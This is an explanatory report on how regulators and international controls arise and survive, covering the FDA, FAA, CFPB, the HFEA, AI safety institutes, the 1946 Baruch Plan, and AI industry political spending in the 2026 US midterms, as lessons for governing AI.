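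Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices, and a Senate committee had gutted his bill in June 1962. The *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story in July, and Congress passed a strengthened bill in October. Companies now had to supply "substantial evidence of efficacy", according to OncoZine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation*, and wait for the FDA's approval. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so a test of efficacy would not have stopped it. The disaster persuaded Congress to pass a requirement that Kefauver already wanted for other reasons, although his proposals on prices and patents failed.

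In both 1938 and 1962 the FDA already existed and was ready to use the opening. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a critical review of a later book by Carpenter, says he documents how FDA officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence. The agency can still keep a new drug off the market, though Congress has pressed it to decide faster. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews since 1992, and in exchange the FDA works to deadlines, at first twelve months for a standard drug and later ten.

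### Air traffic

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were flying in airspace where no controller was responsible for keeping them apart. A few months before the crash, President Eisenhower had appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to plan a modern air traffic system. In May 1957 Curtis recommended a new independent agency, but Congress created only a temporary board to develop equipment.

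In April and May 1958, two more collisions, each between an airliner and a military jet, killed 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for a permanent agency the day after the second, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act three months later, in August. Curtis's plan had been available for a year by then, and the collision that people usually credit with the law had happened more than two years before.

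The Act gave one agency, the Federal Aviation Agency, control of both civil and military air traffic and the power to make safety rules and certify aircraft and pilots. In 1967 the agency joined the new Department of Transportation and became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It has kept almost all of those powers but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found serious failings in that arrangement, and in 2020 Congress required the FAA to supervise it more closely.

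### Agencies that lost their mandates

The Minerals Management Service was a much less durable regulator. Interior Secretary James Watt created it by administrative order in 1982, after an inquiry found that oil companies were underpaying the government. It leased the seabed to those companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. Within a month Watt's successor Ken Salazar ordered the agency's break-up, and by October 2011 separate bodies handled leasing, revenue and safety. Salazar didn't need a vote in Congress because the agency had been created by order. The government's powers over offshore drilling came from statutes, and they passed to the new bodies.

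A statute gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stronger but incomplete protection. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed such an agency in 2007, and Congress created it in 2010 after the financial crisis. To keep later Congresses from underfunding the bureau, the law lets it draw money from the Federal Reserve. In 2025 the Trump administration began trying to dismantle it, and Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw.

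The CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, then declined to request more money, citing a Justice Department opinion that the Federal Reserve had no "combined earnings" to share while its interest costs exceeded its income. Three federal judges have rejected that reading, the latest in September 2026, as Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026) reports. In June an appeals court blocked a plan to immediately cut about two-thirds of the staff, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026).

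The CFPB therefore still exists, but it does much less. It has lost nearly 30% of its staff since September 2024, according to FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB's security program has foundational 'weaknesses,' OIG says*. In the year to June 2026, it started one public enforcement action, ended 16 existing orders early and closed about 40% of its pending investigations, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift in the Bureau's Regulatory* (2026). Courts can order a director to request funding, but they can hardly make him investigate banks vigorously. The law firm Ballard Spahr, in *The CFPB Has Retreated, But The Consumer Financial Services Protection Enforcement Ecosystem* (2026), thinks the bureau could regain its former stature from January 2029, when the next president takes office. Until then, the firm expects private lawyers and other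 public bodies to bring more of the cases the CFPB has dropped.

The FDA may have fared better than the CFPB because companies can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The drug industry therefore has a reason to want the agency well staffed, and since 1992 it has helped pay for that. Lenders can carry on as before if the CFPB does nothing, so they benefit from a weak bureau. If this is right, an AI agency that must approve models before release would be harder to weaken than one that receives reports and prosecutes violations. But the law would have to require explicit approval. If companies could release a model whenever the government failed to object in time, as drug companies could with new drugs before 1962, an understaffed agency would let models through by default.

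An approval power is vulnerable to pressure for speed, because the companies that want the agency staffed also want quick decisions. Carpenter and co-authors found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline, although the agency disputed their data. A company racing to release an AI model would presumably push at least as hard for a quick decision.

### A British regulator built without a disaster

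In 1978 Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born healthy in Oldham. Nobody had died, but people disagreed strongly about whether scientists should experiment on human embryos. In 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock for advice. Its 1984 report recommended an independent licensing authority and a ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

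Parliament nearly banned embryo research instead. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban it, but opponents used up the time available and the bill lapsed. A month later the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary authority, which inspected clinics and approved research without legal power. Researchers spent the next five years explaining their work to politicians. In April 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow the research under licence, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) opened in 1991.

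The HFEA has lasted well. In 2010 a new government planned to abolish it and divide its work among other regulators, but dropped the plan after a consultation. The 14-day limit survived Parliament's 2008 revision of the law and was still in force in 2025, when the HFEA itself was recommending an extension to 28 days. Working on embryos without a licence is a crime, so clinics and scientists depend on the HFEA, just as drug companies depend on the FDA.

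This history shows that a country can create a durable regulator without a disaster. However, the threat of a ban gave scientists a reason to want regulation, much as a disaster might have done. The authority also had a modest number of clinics and laboratories to inspect and a clear limit defined in days, whereas there is no comparable number for when an AI model becomes dangerous. Most importantly, the Act came eight years after the committee was appointed. That would be far too slow for someone who expects AI to match top experts by 2030, although a voluntary authority was at work within three years.

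### AI safety institutes under new governments

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release and without any disaster. Neither began with a statute or the power to make companies hand over models for testing, so both relied on voluntary agreements.

Labour won Britain's general election in July 2024 and kept the institute the Conservatives had founded. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued its research on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons.

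The American institute fared worse. President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of its work on his first day back in office, and its director left a few weeks later. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would still test models for national security risks and work with developers through voluntary agreements, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. In July, Trump's AI Action Plan gave it more testing work.

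Both institutes have therefore survived a change of governing party by concentrating on risks that the new government also cared about. This is mildly encouraging for people who want to build institutions early, but it is weak evidence that such bodies are safe. If a change of party had a one-in-three chance of closing such an institute, both would still survive 44% of the time. They also had little power to take away, and an institute that could block a product release would make more enemies. Attempts to close an agency can also come late, as the CFPB was well over a decade old before a president tried to dismantle it.

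The American centre is also in the same legal position as the Minerals Management Service, since a future Commerce secretary could close or reorganise it without a vote in Congress. A statute would at least let somebody sue, as the CFPB's defenders have. The research staff may be harder to protect, because a court order won't bring back the people who know how to test a model if they leave.

### Disasters that produced no agency

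Histories of regulators have the same gap as histories of successful proposals, because few people write about the many disasters that led to no new regulator.

| Disaster | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Johnstown flood, Pennsylvania, 1889 | A dam failure killed more than 2,200 people | The state regulated dams only in 1913, after another failure |
| Hawks Nest tunnel, West Virginia, 1930–31 | Hundreds of workers died from breathing silica dust | Congress held hearings in 1936 but created no federal workplace safety agency until 1970 |
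| Texas City ship explosions, 1947 | About 580 people died | Congress compensated victims in 1955 but created no new regulator |
| Equifax data breach, 2017 | Hackers took the personal data of about 147 million Americans | Equifax paid a settlement, and Congress created no data protection agency |

Nobody has a complete list of disasters to show how often one leads to a new agency, and compiling it would mean deciding which disasters count. The cases above still show that a large death toll isn't enough, because the Johnstown flood killed about twenty times as many people as Elixir Sulfanilamide and led to no new agency.

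Comparing disasters within one industry avoids some of this problem, since the technology and the interest groups stay roughly the same. Steamboat explosions led to no safety law in 1824 or 1830, a weak one in 1838 and a strong one in 1852. An inspection bill failed in 1832, so having a bill ready can't be the whole explanation. By 1838 Congress also had the Franklin Institute's research, a president who wanted a law, and a bill that had already passed one chamber. By 1852 it also had fourteen years' experience of the first law's faults. The weak law didn't prevent a stronger one, contrary to a simple theory of lock-in, but passengers waited a long time for it.

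Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923, or 85%, still existed in 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that about 60% of agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997, although other agencies took over some of their work. Kaufman's method missed every organisation that began after 1923 and closed before 1973, and many of those in his sample had already survived their riskiest early years. A new AI agency would be more like those in Lewis's study. He found that political turnover, which brings an agency's opponents to power, was a major cause of termination.

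## The Baruch Plan and the attempt to control atomic weapons in 1946

A government can create or close its own safety agency, but an agency with power over a weapon in every country needs the consent of governments that may be preparing to fight one another. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for half a year over such an agency for atomic energy and agreed on nothing. If an agreement was possible that year, this was a very serious missed opportunity. If it wasn't, better preparation in Washington would have achieved little.

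### What the scientists expected

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory secretly warned the American government that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940, and that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, probably had uranium. It estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

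The Franck Report urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, on a desert or barren island, before using it on Japan. It argued that a country that had suddenly destroyed a city would find it hard to convince others that it wanted to abolish the weapon. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the government's Scientific Panel disagreed because it thought no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender. In August 1945, American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

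The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had usually said it would take twenty. His confidence was based partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so few people could check his reasoning. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that President Truman believed him in early 1946. This made an agreement seem less urgent, because a year's delay would use up only a twentieth of a twenty-year monopoly, rather than a quarter of a four-year one.

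### An authority that would own the mines

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a system of control. That March, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) gave the State Department a detailed proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after the two officials who oversaw it.

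In Atomic Archive's excerpt from *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants dismiss a simple promise not to use atomic weapons as unrealistic and conclude that adding inspectors would not provide adequate security. The same uranium and much of the same equipment can be used to generate power or make bombs, so if every country ran its own plants, inspectors would have to guess what each country intended.

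The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and operate every dangerous plant. Opening a national uranium mine would itself break the rules, so inspectors would only have to find the mine. A country that wanted a power station could get a licence and fuel from the Authority. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that, if the agreement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its territory, no country would have a decisive lead.

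The plan depended on a technical idea that didn't work as its supporters hoped. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb's design, suggested "denaturing" nuclear fuel by adding another form of the same element, so that it would still produce power but would be very hard to turn into a weapon. If this worked, countries could safely run their own power stations. Other scientists objected within weeks, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the planners could plausibly have seen the problem. The governance proposal had a gap that only technical research could have filled, and the talks began before anyone had done that research.

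### Who would go first

In its chapter on the transition, the consultants' report (Atomic Archive's text) requires only that the Authority begin with raw materials, because nothing else could work until it controlled them. Governments would negotiate the order of the remaining steps. During the transition, the American bombs and factories would stay in the United States, so the Americans would still be ahead if the plan broke down. The Soviet Union would have to let foreign surveyors in long before the Americans gave up their last bomb.

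Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any country that broke the agreement. Under his plan, none of the five permanent members of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole system, including the punishments, was working.

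The dispute over the veto became the most public, though it probably mattered least. Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries would have to decide whether to fight it, and a Security Council veto couldn't stop them. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates who applauded Baruch's speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". But Baruch had told Americans so often that the clause was essential that he could hardly give it up.

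Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then set up a system of control.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys and takes control of raw materials | The same, after a treaty that fixes punishments | A treaty bans atomic weapons |
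| American bombs | Given up late, on a date to be negotiated | Given up once controls and punishments work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns them | The Authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them |
| Violations | No set punishment | Swift punishment, no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

An invented example shows why neither side could accept the order of steps the other proposed. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 10 to each country. If the Soviet Union opens its territory first and the United States then backs out, the Soviet Union loses 15, because American bomber crews now know where its plants are. It should go first only if it thinks the Americans are more than 60% likely to keep their word. If the United States disarms first and the Soviet Union secretly builds a bomb, the United States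 loses 30, so it needs to be more than 75% sure that the Soviets will keep theirs. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will cheat, both will refuse to go first, even though both would prefer the completed agreement to none.

Negotiators often divide a bargain into small steps so that neither side risks much at once. A country can dismantle its bombs a few at a time, but it cannot take back information it has disclosed. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, told the president that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Inspections had the same drawback at every stage, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombs.

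The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. According to the historian David Holloway, who examines Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they did not address international control. In November Stalin let him propose permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

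On 30 December the Commission adopted a report that contained Baruch's main demands, including the ban on vetoes. The vote was ten to nothing, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the *New York Herald Tribune* account reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Commission could only make recommendations, and the Soviet Union could block them in the Security Council. Five days before the vote, Soviet physicists had started their first nuclear reactor. OSTI's *international control*, part of an official American history of the Manhattan Project, describes the plan as a "dead letter" by early 1947.

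### A secrecy law in the middle of the talks

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech, while the Commission was meeting. The Act put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy in the United States. It also forbade exchanging information on its industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

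The law probably did little damage to the talks with the Soviet Union. Baruch had already said that, until countries ratified a treaty, the United States would reveal only enough to explain its proposals, and the law provided that any later treaty would override it. The law did more harm to relations with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed during the war to go on cooperating, but they kept the agreement so secret that most American policymakers didn't know about it. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, though it might well have done so without the law, and tested one in 1952. Congress had written the restriction during a spy scandal in 1946, and didn't allow close cooperation with Britain on weapons again until 1958.

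Zaidi and Dafoe think the timing did harm in other ways. Republicans mostly wanted the armed forces to have more say over atomic energy at home, which brought them closer to the military's opposition to international control. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest the division might have been less sharp if the two debates hadn't coincided. The scientists who supported international control were also too few to use the political openings both at home and abroad, and they were spending their time lobbying Congress. The historian Barton Bernstein judged that in 1946 they gave far more thought to civilian control than to American plans for an international agreement.

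### Whether there was an opening to miss

Several historians put much of the blame on American choices. Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government would take the risks the other required, and that American officials never seriously considered offering terms the Soviet Union might accept. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) describes leaders who mistook a short monopoly for a lasting diplomatic advantage. In a 1982 article, Larry Gerber linked the Baruch Plan to wider American aims for the postwar world. If he is right, Baruch's personality and the changes he made mattered less.

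The Acheson–Lilienthal Report supports Gerber on this point. Baruch made the American offer harsher, but the report's more generous version would also have required the Soviet Union to open up first and left the United States ahead in the meantime. A better diplomat would not have removed that problem.

Holloway doubts that any American offer would have worked. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The cables show that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, but Holloway says this doesn't mean they thought an agreement was possible or desirable. They wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticise the American plan and offer a reasonable-sounding alternative. Forty years later Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would not have given up building the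 bomb.

Gromyko's recollection is less conclusive than it first appears, because he added that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up atomic weapons either. If Stalin refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their bombs, an offer to give them up early might have changed his mind. Nobody can test this, because the United States never made the offer. But Stalin also opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory, and an American government that disarmed without them would have been relying on his word. The evidence favours Holloway's view, at least for the period from August 1945 onwards.

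An earlier chance for an agreement is harder to rule out. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb and begin negotiating before anyone had used it. Churchill responded that Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes". Stalin's spies had already told him about the project, so the Americans would have revealed less than they feared. They also had no bombs to give up yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar case for bargaining over superintelligence before anyone has it. But Bohr's proposal had no details about inspection, and Stalin had begun a small atomic programme in 1943.

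In Kingdon's terms, all three streams had come together in Washington by the spring of 1946: the public was frightened, the State Department had a plan, and the president was willing to present it. But an international agreement also needed a willing Soviet government, and work on American policy could have achieved very little while the main obstacle was in Moscow. If, for example, there was a 20% chance that the United States would offer generous terms and a 5% chance that Stalin would accept them, the chance of a deal was 1%. Doubling the first figure would have raised it only to 2%.

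### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude

In their study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Zaidi and Dafoe reach a similar conclusion about 1946. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, and they doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have prevented it. A different outcome, they think, would have required something as drastic as Stalin dying in 1945, or two powers equal in both atomic and conventional weapons.

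Zaidi and Dafoe still find reasons for hope for people who want to control other powerful technologies. The United States officially proposed giving an international body control of its most powerful weapon, which would normally have sounded absurd. They attribute this to the shock of the bomb, a recent world war and the prestige of the scientists. But support was weak, because many officials backed international control only while it was popular or required no sacrifice from the United States, and dropped it when relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, changed his mind several times in nine months about what to ask of the Soviet Union. He made his final and boldest proposal just before he retired, so Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for allies among officials who are about to leave office.

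Secrecy also made policy worse. In January 1946, military planners assumed they could use 196 atomic bombs, when the United States had about seven. Hardly any of the officials protecting the arsenal knew it was so small.

A closing policy window can encourage recklessness as well as cooperation. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war. James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, wrote in 1947 that the years before another country could attack with weapons of mass destruction were "our years of opportunity". People who warn that time is running out to control AI can't assume that everyone they convince will want a treaty.

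Zaidi and Dafoe rely mainly on other historians' work, above all Herken's, and they admit that much more of it covers the American side than the Soviet side. Because they treat the whole episode as one observation, they draw their lessons more from how people made particular decisions than from how the talks ended. This is sensible, but it makes the study better evidence about how officials behave when a new technology frightens them than about how often international control fails.

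### Later agreements

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States could no longer offer to give up a monopoly, though the opening may not have ended then. The Soviet test also led the Americans to develop the hydrogen bomb, which they tested in 1952. Stalin died in March 1953. That December, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would receive some of the nuclear powers' uranium and put it to peaceful use.

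That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957 with the Soviet Union as a member, but it was much weaker than the body the consultants had wanted in 1946. It doesn't own the world's uranium mines or run its dangerous plants. Its inspectors check that countries don't turn civilian material into weapons, and at first they inspected only some facilities. The agency became more useful over time. It provided the forum for the Chernobyl conventions of 1986, and after the Gulf War of 1991 revealed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, governments gave it wider powers to look for undeclared sites. But the American policy that produced it, "Atoms for Peace", also spread nuclear technology. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States.

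In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Five had tested them when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and nine have them now. The treaty let those five keep their weapons, though they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build any and accepted IAEA inspections. The treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

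These agreements were possible partly because they avoided the question of who would go first, since neither superpower had to disarm or open its weapons plants. Both also wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that a single monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. That is a reasonable lesson about what governments will accept, but it doesn't show that partial enforcement is enough, since the superpowers had close to 40,000 warheads between them when they signed the treaty.

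By then the world had lost the chance to eliminate the weapons and be sure they were gone. If inspectors could estimate how many bombs' worth of material a country had made to within 5%, their error at the end of 1947, when the United States had 13 bombs, would have been less than one bomb. By 1959 the world had more than 10,000 bombs, and the error would have been about 500. The Soviet Union acknowledged in 1955 that inspectors couldn't rule out hidden weapons. Because the stockpiles had grown, no later change in political mood could have restored the lost chance. Barnett makes the same kind of argument about copies of dangerous AI models.

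The later history of arms control offers some encouragement to people who want an AI treaty. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which led the two superpowers to freeze the number of missile launchers in 1972, as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate. But Zaidi and Dafoe note that this precedent is weaker for AI. Once a country can strike back after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, so it can accept a limit. They see no obvious point at which better AI would stop giving a country an advantage. Inspectors can also control uranium with little disruption to the rest of the economy, which would be much harder with AI, even though the United States and China have some control over the supply of AI chips.

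## Whether delay strengthens the AI industry's hand in politics

No large industry depended on atomic energy in 1946, so the Baruch Plan met resistance from governments but hardly any from companies. AI companies already earn billions of dollars. Advocates of putting governance first expect these companies to become harder to regulate every year, because a growing industry gains money and allies.

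### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of people

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat much larger ones. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $400 million each and would be worth $20 to each of 200 million people. The public would gain $4 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But each company would be willing to spend $50 million to stop the rule, while hardly anyone would give up a day's work for $20. People also get the benefit whether or not they campaign for it, so each is tempted to leave the campaigning to others.

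George Stigler, another economist, argued in 1971 that industries use the same advantage to obtain regulation as well as block it. A well-organised industry can supply the votes and campaign money that politicians need, and in return it may get rules that keep new competitors out.

Growth adds to this advantage. A bigger company has more to spend and more employees whose jobs depend on it. Businesses that rely on its products will object to a rule that takes those products away. Towns start to rely on taxes from data centers, and armed forces on AI software. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each and reports that both are moving towards selling shares to the public. Once pension funds own those shares, a rule that lowers their price will cost millions of savers money.

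### What the AI groups spent in 2026

Much of the industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national framework that overrides state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million on 50 races. Four people gave $75 million of the money raised: the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. This fits Olson's theory, since four rich donors can organise far more easily than millions of voters.

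Leading the Future claimed much more, saying in April that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be unpaid pledges, and some may have gone to an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. The main committee reported to the Federal Election Commission that it had $51.1 million at the end of March. By mid-October it had $23.8 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*.

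The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Citation Needed says that most of Public First's money comes from Anthropic. The company gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million in all, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

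UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites CNBC's comparison of spending on federal races, based on filings up to 20 October. Leading the Future had spent about $34 million, and groups that want stronger safeguards had spent $39 million. Supporters of regulation had slightly outspent their opponents, which Olson's theory would not predict. But they could do so largely because an AI company, Anthropic, was on their side, and it could stop paying if its interests changed.

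Meta concentrated on state politics. It put $65 million into four super PACs but later took back $25 million, according to a New York Times report that The Daily Beast summarises in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*.

### What the money achieved

The two networks' biggest contest was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost 39% to 35%. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so an advocate of regulation still won the nomination.

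Both networks mostly avoided close races in the general election. A few days before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races. Leading the Future's largest exception was South Carolina, where two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". The Democrats backed by Public First did better than the Republicans it backed, several of whom lost. Its winning candidates included Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had promoted AI regulation as a state legislator.

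These defeats don't prove that AI money hurt the candidates who received it. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The losing Republicans might have lost by wider margins without the money.

The networks' victories are just as hard to interpret. If a committee gives money to 50 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, it can expect 47 or 48 victories even if its money changes nothing. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes such giving as a deliberate strategy to reward likely winners and inflate the success rate. A candidate in a safe seat may still remember who helped, so the money could buy access without affecting any election.

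The industry could also gain influence through fear, because a legislator who sees a committee spend $8 million against Bores may decide not to sponsor an AI bill. Congress has shown little sign of this so far. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it a month after Bores lost, and many House Democrats were pressing for a vote by September. But the break-in at Hugging Face had given them an unusually good reason to speak up, so a quieter year would be a fairer test of whether such spending deters legislators.

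The industry did best in California's legislative races. Ada Briceño, a labour leader endorsed by the state Democratic Party, led her main Democratic rival in her own campaign's polls in April. Interest groups, including Meta, Google and Airbnb, then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him, and she lost in the primary. Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026) counts at least nine new Democratic legislators with business backing. One committee funded mostly by Meta and Google spent $17 million, and another, whose main donors were the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen and the investor Tim Draper, spent $24 million. The two committees accounted for 30% of all independent spending on the state's legislative races.

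Not all of that money won allies for AI companies. Larsen himself wants California to stop building data centers until it has more AI regulation. Still, voters know little about most candidates for a state legislature, so a few million dollars probably have more effect there than in a Senate race. California also passed the first state law on frontier models, and its legislators will decide whether to strengthen it.

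### Lobbying, revenue and the example of Facebook

Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. That is less than half of 1% of the American AI market's 2025 revenue, which the Center puts at $41 billion. The largest technology companies also spent around $400 billion that year on capital projects, much of it on data centers. They could easily have afforded political donations ten times as large.

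Several donors cut back instead. Besides Meta's refunds, Brockman withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If he is right, the industry won't necessarily gain political power as it gets richer.

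Lobbying is cheaper and less visible than campaigning. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose nearly sevenfold, from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while its revenue roughly tripled. Two years of data provide little evidence about the long run, but Facebook's disclosures cover more than a decade.

| | 2009 | 2020 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's federal lobbying | $0.2 million | $19.7 million | About 95 times |
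| Facebook's revenue | $0.78 billion | $86 billion | About 110 times |

Facebook therefore spent roughly one dollar in 4,000 on federal lobbying in both years. This supports the idea that political spending grows with an industry. It is less clear whether power grew as fast, because companies also lobby more when they are in trouble. Facebook's spending rose from $11.5 million in 2017 to $16.7 million in 2019, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over its handling of users' data made Congress much more hostile.

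Congress didn't pass a general privacy law in those years, which suited the platforms at first. Then California passed its own in 2018, and other states followed. Technology companies began asking for a federal law that would replace the state ones. In 2022 a House committee approved such a bill 53 to 2, but it never reached the floor, partly because Californians in Congress didn't want to weaken their state's law. By 2025 about twenty states had general privacy laws. Years of growth and lobbying had helped the companies avoid a federal law, but weren't enough to get one passed when they wanted it.

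### How data centers created an organised opposition

Olson's theory also explains why data centers became a political problem. The benefits of a new AI model are spread across millions of users, but the noise, construction and pressure on the electricity supply affect particular towns. Suppose a data center costs each of 500 nearby households $5,000 in lost property value. Those households would have far more reason to attend a planning meeting than someone who would gain $20 from a safety rule, and they would already know one another. The industry creates such groups wherever it builds data centers.

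In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. Stan reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Candidates for both governor and Congress noticed this opposition. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* how Sherrod Brown used unease about data centers to unseat a Republican senator in Ohio.

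Some people also oppose AI development itself. CNBC's survey found that 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause developing advanced AI until Congress passes rules, while 32% wanted them to continue. Support for a pause is harder to organise than to express in a poll, and it may fade if AI drops out of the news.

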